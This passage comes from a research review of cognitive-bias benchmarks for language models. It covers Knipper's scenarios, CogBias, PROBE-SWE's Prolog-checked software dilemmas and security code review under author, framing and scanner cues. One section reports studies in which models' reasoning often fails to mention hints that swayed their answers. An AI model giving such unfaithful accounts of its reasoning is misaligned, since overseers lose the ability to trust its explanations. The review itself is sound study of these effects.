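Each of their scenarios has an answer that counts as biased, and the score is how often a model gives it. Averaged over the eight biases, this ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. They did not compare a control version with a treatment version, so these percentages include answers that a model would also have given in a control version. Some of the scoring is also open to the same objection as Talboy and Fuller's librarian question. In one scenario, the model must guess whether a casually dressed man with tattoos or a formally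 dressed man is the photographer. Only "It could be either" counts as unbiased, although clothes may give weak evidence of a person's job.

Knipper and colleagues write that models with more than 32 billion parameters can reduce bias by up to 39.5%. That figure equals the gap between o4-mini and Qwen2.5-0.5B, which come from different companies and differ in far more than size. A more informative comparison is within the Qwen2.5 family, where the share of biased answers fell from 57.3% at 0.5 billion parameters to 30.6% at both 32 billion and 72 billion. Size made almost no difference to representativeness bias, the kind in the photographer question.

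Malberg and colleagues had found no clear link between size and bias. Both teams tested the same four Llama models, and their results run in nearly opposite directions:

| Model | Average absolute score, Malberg and colleagues | Biased answers, Knipper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.32 | 54.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.37 | 46.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35 | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.41 | 26.5% |

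Low capability may explain part of this, as it did for the small GPT-3 models on Hagendorff and colleagues' puzzles. Llama 3.2 1B failed to choose any option in 33% of the tests by Malberg and colleagues. A larger model may respond to more cues, yet still avoid an obvious trap when one option is plainly the careful answer. Either way, a ranking of models from least to most biased would depend on the benchmark.

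Knipper and colleagues also wrote every prompt at five levels of detail. Level 1 gives the bare question, and level 2 adds context and restates the request. Level 3 lists the steps to take, level 4 describes what a good answer looks like, and level 5 adds true background information. The table shows the percentage of biased answers, averaged over all models.

| Level | Availability | Framing | Representativeness | Overattribution | All eight biases |
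|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.8 | 52.7 | 55.8 | 33.3 | 39.0 |
| 2 | 17.9 | 49.1 | 60.4 | 41.5 | 36.8 |
| 3 | 13.2 | 43.9 | 49.8 | 47.7 | 35.6 |
| 4 | 12.9 | 46.2 | 49.3 | 45.3 | 34.5 |
| 5 | 13.4 | 45.1 | 51.5 | 46.1 | 34.5 |

More detail helped most with availability, where biased answers fell by 14.9 percentage points. But it worsened overattribution, the habit of blaming someone's character instead of their circumstances, such as deciding that an irritable job candidate is a poor fit without asking whether something is wrong. Biased answers for this bias rose by 14.4 points between levels 1 and 3, well above the 8.8% in the paper's abstract. Knipper and colleagues suggest that the added context drew the models' attention to the misleading part of the scenario.

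The added detail may not have caused the improvements. The prompts at levels 3 and 4 often included instructions to be "objective", "accurate" or "fair", so they combined extra detail with a request to avoid bias. Testing a long prompt without those words would separate the two effects.

### Adding biases that come from training

A list drawn from psychology leaves out faults that arise from how developers train chat models, so *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds some. It sorts biases into four families by presumed mechanism: errors in judging probabilities and making decisions, errors caused by how information is presented, errors caused by prior beliefs and social cues, and response biases. It attributes response biases to training on human ratings, which can reward a model for agreeing with the user, writing at length or sounding positive.

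Researchers can therefore form hypotheses by asking which habits training rewards, and test for those habits without a human experiment to copy. The tests themselves still draw partly on psychology, however. Huang and colleagues measured response biases with BiasMonkey, an existing set of questions about biases that survey researchers know well in people, such as a tendency to agree or to be swayed by the order of the options.

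On those questions, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B chose the first option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 36.8% expected by chance. But survey options often come in a meaningful order, such as from "agree" to "disagree", so the rate alone can't show whether the models favored the first position or the answer that happened to be there.

The effect of warning a model about a bias did differ between families of bias. Huang and colleagues compared prompts that encouraged a bias with prompts that discouraged it. Discouraging the bias improved their measure of independence from option order by 40.5 points for response biases and raised accuracy by 5.9 points for social biases, but it lowered accuracy by 4.4 points for judgment biases. A tester could use these results to decide which faults a better prompt might fix.

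It's less clear that the families reflect separate mechanisms. For the judgment family, Huang and colleagues reused all 30 biases from Malberg and colleagues, including the framing effect, which their own scheme places under the presentation of information. They also tried to reduce bias by altering the models' internal activity as the models ran. For each family, they calculated an adjustment from the difference in activity between biased and unbiased prompts. An adjustment made for one family worked almost as well on the others, and random adjustments reduced bias only slightly less. If each family had its own mechanism, one would expect the matching adjustment to do much better.

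### Biased users

All of these benchmarks present each question in isolation, but people usually question a chat model mid-conversation, when they may have already revealed their own biases. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested whether biased user messages make a model more biased. They paired nine of the biases from Malberg and colleagues with nine kinds of biased user message, making 81 combinations. A model wrote 300 messages for each combination, and three other models checked that every message was natural and showed the intended bias.

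Weerasekara and colleagues added a neutral message as a third condition, because comparing a biased message with no message would mix the effect of the bias with the effect of turning a single question into a conversation. The table gives the average absolute bias scores.

| Model | No message | Neutral message | Biased message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.350 | 0.436 | 0.401 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.424 | 0.485 | 0.446 |
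| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.293 | 0.330 |
| GPT-4o | 0.378 | 0.397 | 0.378 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.467 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.367 | 0.414 | 0.407 |
| Phi-4 | 0.437 | 0.488 | 0.470 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.342 | 0.400 | 0.372 |

Six of the eight models scored higher after a biased message than after none. A neutral message raised the score in seven models, and in six of those by more than a biased message did, so the higher scores don't appear to come from the users' biases spreading to the models. Weerasekara and colleagues suggest that an openly stated bias triggers resistance the models learned in training.

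The models did not adopt the particular bias in the message either. For Llama 3.1 8B, replacing a neutral message with a biased one lowered the score by 0.020 when the message showed the bias under test and by 0.026 when it showed a different one, a difference well within chance. The planning fallacy (underestimating how long a task will take) was an exception, as its score rose in all eight models whichever bias the user showed.

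We can't tell from these absolute scores what kind of change the messages caused. Malberg and colleagues' random program scored 0.54, so a message that only made a model's answers more erratic would also raise its score. So would a message that moved the model further against the human bias. Averages that keep the sign would distinguish these cases from a stronger human-like bias.

The paper also describes its scoring in two ways. In the main text, the models give two numerical answers, which Weerasekara and colleagues score with the formula from Malberg and colleagues. In an appendix, the models choose between A, B and C, and the choice scores 0, 0.5 or 1 depending on how biased it is. Random answers would average about 0.5 on that scale too. Every score in the table is below that, so more erratic answers could explain the increases under either method.

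## Software-engineering dilemmas checked by a logic program

A bias test works only if the cue gives no good reason to change the answer, and several of the templates by Malberg and colleagues fail this condition. PROBE-SWE, a benchmark that Sovrano and colleagues published in 2025, uses logic programs to check this condition. It asks models for advice rather than code, on everyday software-engineering decisions such as whether to test a program further before releasing it. Each dilemma comes as a pair of prompts. A model translates both into Prolog, a programming language of facts and rules, and the two programs must reach the same decision in the same number of steps.

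### Eight biases from eight families

Sovrano and colleagues used a taxonomy from information systems research that sorts biases into eight families. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering*, by Mohanani, Salman and colleagues, had earlier applied it to 65 software engineering studies from 1990 to 2016, which covered 37 biases. PROBE-SWE includes the most studied bias in each family. The table gives the number of studies per family and a typical cue from the benchmark.

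| Family | Bias chosen | Typical cue | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | Confirmation bias | The developer's usual method has always worked well | 30 |
| Stability | Anchoring | The text suggests a price or time estimate | 29 |
| Action-oriented | Overconfidence | The developer feels sure that no problems will turn up | 22 |
| Pattern recognition | Availability | A search turns up an outdated Reddit post | 19 |
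| Perception | Framing effect | Flattering words describe the wrong option | 9 |
| Memory | Hindsight bias | A system failure follows the decision | 6 |
| Decision | Hyperbolic discounting (preferring a small early reward to a larger later one) | The text stresses how quick one option is | 3 |
| Social | Bandwagon effect | A team leader presses for one option | 2 |

Taking one bias per family gives variety but doesn't pick out the biases that matter most to engineers. Only two of the 65 studies examined the bandwagon effect. The families are also rough, since two of the researchers sorted the biases independently and agreed on only 55% of them, and information bias and representativeness fitted no family. The studies also predate AI coding assistants. *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Zhou, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) offers newer categories from a study of developers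 who work with language models.

### From 16 pairs to 2,400

Sovrano and colleagues wrote two pairs of dilemmas for each bias, based on problems from the review by Mohanani and colleagues or from a field study of developers. Each dilemma is a short first-person request for advice that ends with options A and B. They wrote the version without the cue first and translated it into Prolog. They rewrote the dilemma if the program and the models they planned to test agreed in fewer than 80% of runs. After a dilemma passed this check, they added the cue, always in favor of the option that the program rejects. The dilemmas averaged 106 words with the cue and 93 without it.

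GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek-R1-Distill (a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to reason before answering) used these 16 pairs as examples to write new ones. Each model produced about 100 valid pairs per bias, for a total of about 300 per bias and 2,400 overall. Researchers can generate new dilemmas this way if they suspect that a model has trained on the old ones. The checks rejected at least 99% of the dilemmas from three other, cheaper models, including the original Llama 3.3 70B.

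### One dilemma through the checks

One of the hand-made dilemmas is about writing tests for a program, and one of its options is a "shallow" testing strategy. The version with the cue adds that this strategy has always worked well in the developer's experience. A much simplified, invented translation might look like this:

```
% rules, shared by both versions
decide_option(user, Option) :-
    strategy(Option, Kind),
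    catches_more_bugs(Kind).
catches_more_bugs(thorough).

% facts, in both versions
strategy(option_A, shallow).
strategy(option_B, thorough).

% extra fact, only in the version with the cue
always_worked_before(shallow).
```

According to the first rule, the right option is the one whose strategy catches more bugs. Prolog tries option A first, cannot establish that shallow tests catch more bugs, and then succeeds with option B. It never looks up the extra fact at the bottom because no rule refers to past success, so the decision and the number of steps are the same in both versions. Comparing step counts as well as decisions is useful because a program could use the cue and still reach the same decision.

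Most of the other checks compare texts by turning each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measuring how similar the lists are, with 1 as the maximum. The table shows how many pairs each check removed across the three generators.

| Check | Condition for keeping a pair | Pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Both programs reach the same decision in the same number of steps | 5,283 |
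| Similar wording | The two versions have a similarity between 0.90 and 0.99 (from 0.85 for framing) | 4,971 |
| Presence of the cue | The generator finds the bias in only one version, where it favors the wrong option | 1,575 |
| Faithful translation | A text rebuilt from the program has a similarity above 0.65 to the original | 1,501 |
| Agreement on the answer | Without the cue, the generator agrees with Prolog in at least four of five runs | 1,282 |
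| No overlap | The pair is not too similar to dilemmas about other biases | 237 |

Only about one pair in seven was kept. For the dilemma about tests, the agreement check requires the generator to reliably choose thorough testing when nobody mentions past success. If it chooses shallow testing once past success is mentioned, it has switched from the answer Prolog supports to the one Prolog rejects. The disease problem had no such standard for a correct answer. But the check covers only the model that wrote the dilemma, so another model might choose the wrong answer even without that cue.

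### What the Prolog check proves

In the example, past success has no effect on Prolog's answer only because the rules leave it out. A sensible developer might think a method with a good record deserves some trust, and a program with that rule would use the cue. The check therefore proves that the cue is irrelevant only under these rules. Sovrano and colleagues chose the rules for the 16 original pairs from familiar best practices, such as avoiding repeated code. The generating model chose the rules for the other pairs. Its instructions named the bias and required the biased program to be a minimal edit of the unbiased one, so the model had been told what to discount before it wrote the rules.

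Three computer scientists reviewed 120 of the generated dilemmas. By majority vote, 99% of the pairs described the same task in both versions, 98% contained the intended bias, and 96% used appropriate best practices. The lowest result was for whether the program matched its dilemma, which the whole proof depends on. A majority accepted the match in 88% of cases, and all three reviewers accepted it in only 77%. The reviewers agreed 89% of the time, but Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, averaged only 0.19. They answered "true" so often that they would have agreed on most items by chance.

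Faulty dilemmas probably don't explain the results. Flip rates correlated very weakly with four indicators of a pair's quality and were slightly higher where the program matched the text more closely.

### Flip rates and complexity

Sovrano and colleagues tested the three generators along with GPT-4.1 nano, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. The average flip rate ranged from 5.9% for anchoring to 35.3% for hindsight bias. Hyperbolic discounting had the second-highest rate.

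The cues for those top two biases are also among the hardest to dismiss as irrelevant. In the hindsight dilemmas, the model judges whether a past decision was appropriate, and the version with the cue includes a failure such as a major outage. The failure is some evidence that the decision was careless, since a short description can't cover everything the developer did. But the question begins "Regardless of the outcome", which makes a changed answer harder to defend. In one dilemma about hyperbolic discounting, the cue emphasizes that collecting data by hand is quick, although in practice it isn't. If the model accepts the user's claim, it has a legitimate reason to prefer that method. The framing cues only add irrelevant praise or criticism, so a changed answer there is better evidence of an error.

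Sovrano and colleagues measured each dilemma's complexity by its number of Prolog steps. The table compares the flip rates of the simplest dilemmas, with up to 4 steps, and the most complex, with more than 11.

| Bias | Difference in flip rate, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | +33.7 |
| Framing effect | +23.1 |
| Availability | +9.8 |
| Bandwagon effect | +8.8 |
| Anchoring | +3.8 |
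| Overconfidence | −1.0 (not significant) |
| Hindsight bias | −17.3 |
| Hyperbolic discounting | −17.7 |

They compare the five increases to how people rely more on shortcuts when a problem is hard, but this doesn't explain the two large decreases. Perhaps a cue that resembles real evidence carries less weight when a longer dilemma supplies more evidence of other kinds, but nobody has tested this. The combined flip rate also rose unevenly, often dipping at the third of the four complexity levels before climbing at the last.

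The number of steps also depends on how the generator wrote the program, because it can encode the same dilemma in a few rules or many. If one generator tended to write both longer programs and more persuasive cues, flip rates would rise with complexity even if complexity had no effect. Comparing simple and complex dilemmas from a single generator would rule this out.

### The same bias in tests by different writers

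Which model wrote the dilemmas affected some results more than complexity did. Every model tested had a flip rate above 11% on the anchoring dilemmas written by DeepSeek-R1-Distill, but close to zero on those written by the two GPT models. The 5.9% average is therefore not typical of any of the three sets. If the rate on both GPT sets were exactly zero, the average on DeepSeek's set would be about 18%. For framing, the flip rate was 39% on DeepSeek's dilemmas and 5% on GPT-4o mini's.

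Even the ranking of the biases depends on which model wrote the dilemmas. In a test that used only GPT-4o mini's framing dilemmas and DeepSeek's anchoring dilemmas, anchoring would appear to be the stronger bias, but DeepSeek's framing dilemmas give a high flip rate. All three generators had the same instructions and hand-made examples, and their dilemmas passed the same kinds of checks. A flip rate from a single generator therefore depends on both the model tested and the set of dilemmas, and it is weak evidence of how prone the model is to that bias in general.

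Sovrano and colleagues interpret the variation as a sign of diversity and suggest that stronger generators could keep the benchmark difficult as models improve. Their results don't show that stronger generators write harder dilemmas. DeepSeek's dilemmas produced the most flips overall, but DeepSeek also had the most pairs rejected as invalid, 7,417 compared with 2,960 for GPT-4.1 mini. The extra flips might come from flaws that the checks missed, although human reviewers found no sign of this. They accepted 95% of the DeepSeek items they checked and between 94% and 97% of those from the other two generators.

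A model could also score too well on tests it wrote. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) examines this risk and notes that using the same model as judge may compound it. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) found almost no such advantage in its own tests, where none of four model families scored highest on the benchmark it had generated. Such an advantage can't explain the anchoring result, because the flip rate changed in the same way for all six models, including three that had written none of the tests.

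Using the generator as judge creates another weakness. In *Bias in the Loop* (2026), two small Qwen models that judged code were very accurate under some prompts when the correct answer came first, but very inaccurate when it came second. PROBE-SWE's check for the cue always shows the judge the unbiased version first, so a similar position bias could lead it to accept bad pairs. The 98% approval from human reviewers suggests that few bad pairs remained.

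### Whether models acknowledge the bias

Sovrano and colleagues also measured how often a model's explanation acknowledged the bias. The average rate across the eight biases ranged from 52% for GPT-4.1 mini to 80% for GPT-4o mini. Rates were lowest for hindsight bias, at 12% to 52% depending on the model, and highest for hyperbolic discounting, at 87% to 99%.

"Acknowledged" overstates what was measured. Each model reviewed its own explanations and judged whether it had been aware of the bias and "decided to endorse the user's bias explicitly". An explanation that recommends a quick fix because it is quick would probably count as acknowledgment, even if it doesn't identify speed as a source of bias. The very high scores for hyperbolic discounting may mean only that the models repeated the user's reason.

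For the same reason, the explanations can serve as a failure marker. Sovrano and colleagues counted keywords in the explanations of dilemmas on which models had changed their answers. With a cue for hyperbolic discounting, the models wrote more about timelines and less about effort and long-term growth. With a cue for the bandwagon effect, they wrote more about the team and what is popular. The models had apparently changed their answers for the predicted reasons.

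Other studies test whether a model mentions a hint that influenced it. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), when researchers inserted an answer into the prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models mentioned artificial cues in 59% of cases, compared with 7% for other models. Its own experiments suggest that this higher rate may not extend to natural influences, such as a job applicant's gender.

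A model can also mention a cue without admitting that it decided to follow it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) measured such admissions in 15 reasoning models and found that they depend on where the cue appears and how directly it states a preference. These percentages can't be compared with PROBE-SWE's because each study counted something different.

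### Remedies

In *Mitigating Prompt-Induced Cognitive Biases in General-Purpose AI for Software Engineering*, Sovrano, Dominici and Bacchelli (2026) tried to lower the flip rates by changing the instructions. They used the same six models and 2,368 of the dilemmas, and ran every version five times. The table shows the main results for all biases combined.

| Added instruction | Flip rate, % |
|---|---|
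| None | 12.9 |
| Reason step by step | 16.1 |
| Explain why the decision might be biased | 13.3 |
| Avoid cognitive bias | 10.3 |
| Act as an unbiased software engineer | 10.2 |
| Avoid bias and act as an unbiased engineer | 8.3 |
| State the relevant best practices, then decide | 7.2 |
| State best practices, then decide, and avoid bias | 6.3 |

The warnings helped a little but produced no statistically significant improvement on any single bias. Stating best practices first and adding a warning roughly halved the flip rate, with significant improvements on six of the eight biases. On the most complex dilemmas, the rate fell only from 17.0% to 12.2%, a drop that could be due to chance.

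Sovrano and colleagues had predicted this effect. They suspected that a cue diverts a model from working out which engineering rules apply, so stating the rules should protect it. Giving the models the benchmark's own rules also worked, with a flip rate of 7.6%. But another explanation is that the original dilemmas left some doubt about which rule should decide, and the models used the user's remarks to settle it. Supplying a rule would remove that doubt, so the cue would no longer affect the answer.

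The exception was sensitivity to hindsight bias, which stating best practices did not reduce and sometimes increased. The benchmark's own rules reduced it more than any other remedy did. When the prompt mentions the outage, a model may choose best practices that explain it, but the benchmark's rules must be the same for both versions.

To test less artificial conversations, the researchers replaced the choice between A and B with "What do you suggest?" They picked 40 dilemmas on which models had flipped without the remedy but not with it. Without the remedy, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B each flipped on only 40% of them. With it, they flipped on 27.5% and 30%, respectively. Some of the change from the earlier results is expected when extreme cases are retested. With so few dilemmas, the remaining benefit of the remedy could be due to chance.

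The researchers then looked for bias cues in DevGPT, a collection of 35,784 prompts that developers had sent to ChatGPT. Software picked out 5,269 coding prompts that might contain a cue, and a manual check confirmed 97, or 1.84% of them. This is a minimum, because nobody checked the prompts that the software had passed over. Only 24 of the 97 cues resembled the wording in PROBE-SWE. None of the five hindsight cues did, so hindsight bias, which has the highest flip rate in the benchmark, has the least support from real prompts. Developers wrote things like "i should have mentioned", which corrects an earlier request and has little to do with judging a decision by its outcome.

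All six models were cheap, and the researchers say stronger models may be more or less sensitive. They estimated that repeating all the experiments would cost about $3,400 on GPT-5.2 and $7,400 on Claude Opus 4.6.

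## Finding security flaws when the description around the code changes

A model that checks code for security flaws can miss a real flaw or flag harmless code. A cue that makes the model flag more code will look helpful to anyone who counts only the flaws it finds, so a fair test has to include harmless code too. Shahriar and colleagues ran such a test in June 2026, keeping the code fixed and changing only the text around it.

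### Choosing biases by what a reviewer sees

Malberg and colleagues chose biases largely by how much researchers had written about them, as did Sovrano and colleagues. Shahriar and colleagues started from more than 150 heuristics and asked what a code-review tool receives besides code. They identified three main kinds of information: who wrote the code, how the task is worded, and what an earlier scan found. They matched each kind to one bias. They excluded hindsight bias because a reviewer doesn't yet know whether the code will cause trouble, and the decoy effect because the reviewer gives a yes-or-no verdict instead of choosing among options.

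Information about the author can trigger the halo effect, the tendency to let a good impression of someone in one respect influence unrelated judgments. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike reported that military officers rated good-looking soldiers as more intelligent and dependable. A model might likewise judge a program by its author's reputation. The wording of the task can produce a framing effect, and an earlier scan result can act as an anchor.

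Each bias has two versions, and each version has a reassuring and an alarming cue:

| Bias | Reassuring cue | Alarming cue |
|---|---|---|
| Halo, security | The author is a principal security engineer who used to work at Google's Project Zero | The author is a newly hired junior developer |
| Halo, efficiency | The author has contributed thousands of changes that made the code faster | The author is new, and another project rejected their inefficient code |
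| Framing, consequences | Recognizing safe code prevents delays from false alarms | Missing a flaw can lead to a security breach |
| Framing, task | Verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines | Identify potential violations of the guidelines |
| Anchoring, verdict | An automated analysis marked the code SAFE | An automated analysis marked the code VULNERABLE |
| Anchoring, check | The code passed its security checks | The code did not pass its security checks |

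A neutral prompt contains only the question of whether the code is safe or vulnerable. Without it, researchers who found a gap between the two cues could not tell which cue had changed the verdict.

Shahriar and colleagues tested eight models on three sets of code. The C and C++ set, PrimeVul, contains 435 functions with a known flaw and the corrected version of each. The other two sets, 970 Python functions and 1,242 Java functions, contain only flawed code, so false alarms can be measured only in C and C++. The models had to give a verdict and an explanation of at most ten words, without writing out their reasoning first.

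### Which cues moved the verdicts

Recall is the share of flawed functions that a model flags. The table shows each model's recall on C and C++ code with the neutral prompt, then the difference in recall between the alarming and reassuring cues, in percentage points. It covers the first version of each bias.

| Model | Neutral recall, % | Halo, security | Framing, consequences | Anchoring, verdict |
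|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 91.3 | +12.6 | +36.3 | +9.2 |
| Llama 3.3 | 52.2 | +17.6 | +35.0 | +40.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 32.6 | +16.9 | +19.8 | +25.4 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 39.3 | +21.6 | +25.5 | +27.7 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 81.6 | +23.5 | +29.7 | −9.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.1 | −4.4 | +21.5 | −9.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1 | −0.7 | +13.6 | +28.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.7 | +3.8 | +19.9 | +4.3 |

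Across all models, versions and languages, average susceptibility was 33.2% for framing, 23.5% for anchoring and 18.4% for halo. Susceptibility is the size of each gap, regardless of direction, divided by the model's neutral recall. A model that finds few flaws to begin with can therefore have a high susceptibility even when the gap is modest. For the framing of consequences, DeepSeek's gap of 19.8 points is 61% of its neutral recall, while Llama 4's gap of 36.3 points is 40%.

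Framing had the largest effect, but the cues fit the definition of a framing effect poorly. The two wordings in the disease problem describe the same outcomes, whereas here one statement mentions the harm from false alarms and the other the harm from missed flaws. A reviewer who learns that false alarms cause delays has a reason to flag less. Shahriar and colleagues concede that the two task wordings aren't equivalent, but they treat the statements about consequences as if they were. The warning about a breach left average recall almost unchanged from neutral, perhaps because the models already treated missed flaws as harmful. The statement about delays lowered average recall by 25 points. Some reduction may be reasonable, but Llama 3.3's recall fell from 52% to 11%, which is hard to justify when a breach usually does far more harm than a delay.

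Naming the security engineer accounted for most of the halo effect. For both Llama models, Mistral and DeepSeek, it lowered recall by 7 to 17 points, while naming the junior developer raised recall by only 3 to 6. Across the four open models other than Llama 3.3, the efficiency and security versions produced nearly equal average gaps, at 18.8 and 18.7 points. Including Llama 3.3 changes the averages to 24.2 and 18.5. An author's record on efficiency had little effect on GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini.

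Some effects were reversed. GPT-5.2 found more flaws when the prompt named the security engineer as the author, and fewer when an earlier analysis had marked the code VULNERABLE. Mistral's answers also shifted away from the explicit verdict, but they shifted toward the milder statement about security checks, with a gap of 21.6 points. Mistral showed this pattern in all three languages, and Shahriar and colleagues could not explain why.

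Claude's halo gap is small because changes in opposite directions nearly cancel out. Claude flagged 12 flawed functions only when the junior developer was the author, and 15 others only when the security engineer was. Shahriar and colleagues interpret this as the result of two opposing influences, but ordinary variation between runs could produce a similar pattern. Counting how many verdicts change when Claude gets the same prompt twice would help distinguish the two explanations.

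The type of flaw also mattered. Some flaws, such as a division by zero, require the reviewer to work out what values a program can produce. Others, such as freeing the same memory twice, tend to leave a recognizable pattern in the code. The first kind, which needs semantic reasoning, had gaps about 2 times as large as the second for halo, 1.6 times for anchoring and 1.3 times for the task wording. The framing of consequences affected both kinds almost equally. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that the models are less certain about the harder flaws, so a weak cue is enough to change the verdict. The comparison covers 14 types of flaw, some with perhaps only nine or ten examples, so a single changed verdict could move the figure for one type by about ten percentage points.

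### Willingness to flag and ability to detect

Higher recall is an improvement only if false alarms don't rise with it. Suppose Mistral reviews 100 flawed functions and 100 corrected ones. At the rates in the study, it flags 64 of each when the author is the security engineer. When the author is the junior developer, it flags 88 flawed functions and 89 corrected ones. Recall rises by 24 points, but precision, the share of flagged functions that are flawed, stays at about 50% (64 of 128, then 88 of 177). The cue made Mistral more likely to flag code but no better at telling flawed functions from corrected ones.

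Across all 48 combinations of model, bias and version, each additional percentage point of recall came with an average increase of 0.994 points in the false-alarm rate. Llama 3.3 was the largest exception in precision. It reached 61% after the statement about delays, but did so by flagging only 46 flawed functions and 30 corrected ones.

Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, separates willingness from ability. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies it to language models with two standard formulas:

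d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

H is the share of flawed functions that the model flags, and F is the share of harmless functions that it flags. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the model tells the two groups apart. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the model needs before it flags a function, so a model with a lower c flags functions more readily. For Mistral, changing the author from the engineer to the junior developer moves c from −0.36 to −1.18, while d′ only moves from 0.01 to −0.06. *Represented but misread* (2026) found a similar pattern in another kind of judgment. In the 14 comparisons where the models' answers could still shift, prompts designed to shift response bias reliably changed the criterion every time but sensitivity only 3 times.

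A sensitivity near zero means that Mistral could barely distinguish flawed functions from corrected ones under either cue. The other models were not much better. Even Gemini, which did best with the neutral prompt, flagged 92% of the flawed functions and about 80% of the corrected ones. The task is hard because the two versions may differ by a single check, and a corrected function may still contain other flaws. Precision stayed flat partly because a model that cannot distinguish the two groups will flag more of both whenever it flags more functions.

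A capable detector that becomes more willing to flag code will usually lose precision. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) tested whether six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, could judge if short programs were correct. When the models gave only a verdict, they rejected 99.0% of the buggy programs and 10.6% of the correct ones. When they also had to explain the verdict and propose a fix, they rejected 99.2% and 16.0%. The longer request made them more willing to reject programs, but they were already rejecting nearly all the buggy ones, so the additional rejections were mostly of correct programs. With equal numbers of buggy and correct programs, precision would drop from 90% to 86%.

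Farrag also found that many programs labeled correct contained real defects. With corrected labels, the rise in false rejections shrank from 5.4 points to 2.2. Nobody appears to have done a similar check on the false alarms in the study by Shahriar and colleagues.

The models' explanations are separate evidence that the cues did not improve detection. GPT-5.2 missed nine flaws both with the neutral prompt and with the junior developer as the author, but flagged the same code when the author was the security engineer. Counting only the verdicts would add nine detections, but GPT-5.2 correctly identified the flaw in two cases and partly identified it in two more. In the other five, it described the wrong problem. In one function, for example, duplicate names in the input could crash the program, but GPT-5.2 reported a nonexistent dangling pointer (a reference to memory that is no longer valid).

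### When it is reasonable to trust an earlier scan

A scan result is evidence about the code, so following it isn't automatically a bias. Thorstad raised the same objection to the anchoring test on Codex. Suppose a scanner catches 70% of flawed functions and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones. If half of all functions are flawed, a VULNERABLE result raises the probability of a flaw from 50% to 78%, and a SAFE result lowers it to 27%. A reviewer who can't tell from the code whether a function is flawed should follow the scanner, and would be right 75% of the time.

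Shahriar and colleagues give two reasons for calling the effect a bias anyway. They argue that if an alarming cue led a model to inspect the code more closely, false alarms should not increase. They also argue that a reassuring cue doesn't remove a flaw, yet models given one miss flaws that they had detected without it. The first argument rules out closer inspection, but a model could also use the cue directly as evidence, and it would then flag more functions, both flawed and sound. The second argument holds only if the models had really detected those flaws. Mistral mostly had not detected them, since it flags more than 80% of all functions with the neutral prompt.

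A change in the criterion can even be too small. *Represented but misread* compares models with an ideal observer who learns how common a particular answer is. If the stated share rises from 20% to 80%, the odds rise from 1:4 to 4:1, so the observer should multiply the odds of that answer by 16 for every text. On a logarithmic scale, pretrained models made 6% to 51% of that change. The same kind of calculation for code review would need the scanner's error rates, which the anchoring prompts did not state. The reversed effects are harder to defend, because a VULNERABLE verdict from an honest scanner is not evidence that code is safe.

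In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models scan results that the models could check against the code. They wrote a static analyzer, a program that examines code without running it. For each risky operation, it notes which safety checks apply and which are missing. They falsified some of these notes on PrimeVul functions. A false assurance listed the missing check as present in a flawed function and cited a line for it, though that line might be only `return -1;`. A false alarm listed the check as still missing from a corrected function. They always compared false notes with true notes about the same operations.

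False assurances made DeepSeek's chat model catch fewer of the flawed functions (64%, down from 75%). False alarms backfired, making it judge more of the corrected functions safe (79%, up from 67%). The model's answers suggest that this happened because it usually looked for a check that a note called missing, and found it, but often just repeated a note's claim that a check was present. According to a word search of its answers, it disputed at least 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

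Liu and Gao then tested seven new models. On average, false assurances moved verdicts 11 points towards SAFE, and false alarms moved them 6 points away from VULNERABLE. If the notes changed only how readily a model flagged code, both kinds should have moved verdicts by similar amounts towards what they claimed. The pattern resembles automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated aids, except that these models relied on the tool mainly when it was reassuring.

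The prompt described the analysis as "exact for this function's code", which gave the models some reason to trust it. But that description also covered the alarms, which the models disputed. A lack of ability doesn't explain the difference very well either. When Liu and Gao asked the DeepSeek model to check each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. It did find assurances somewhat harder overall, refuting every false claim about a function in 36 of 57 cases, compared with 48 of 57 for alarms. A model that accepts a claim the visible code contradicts, when it can usually spot the contradiction, is making a much clearer error than one that follows a bare SAFE label.

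Differences in method could explain why the two studies got different results. The analyzer's notes identify an operation and often a line, whereas a label such as VULNERABLE doesn't show where the flaw might be. Liu and Gao also asked for step-by-step reasoning, which the ten-word explanations were too short for.

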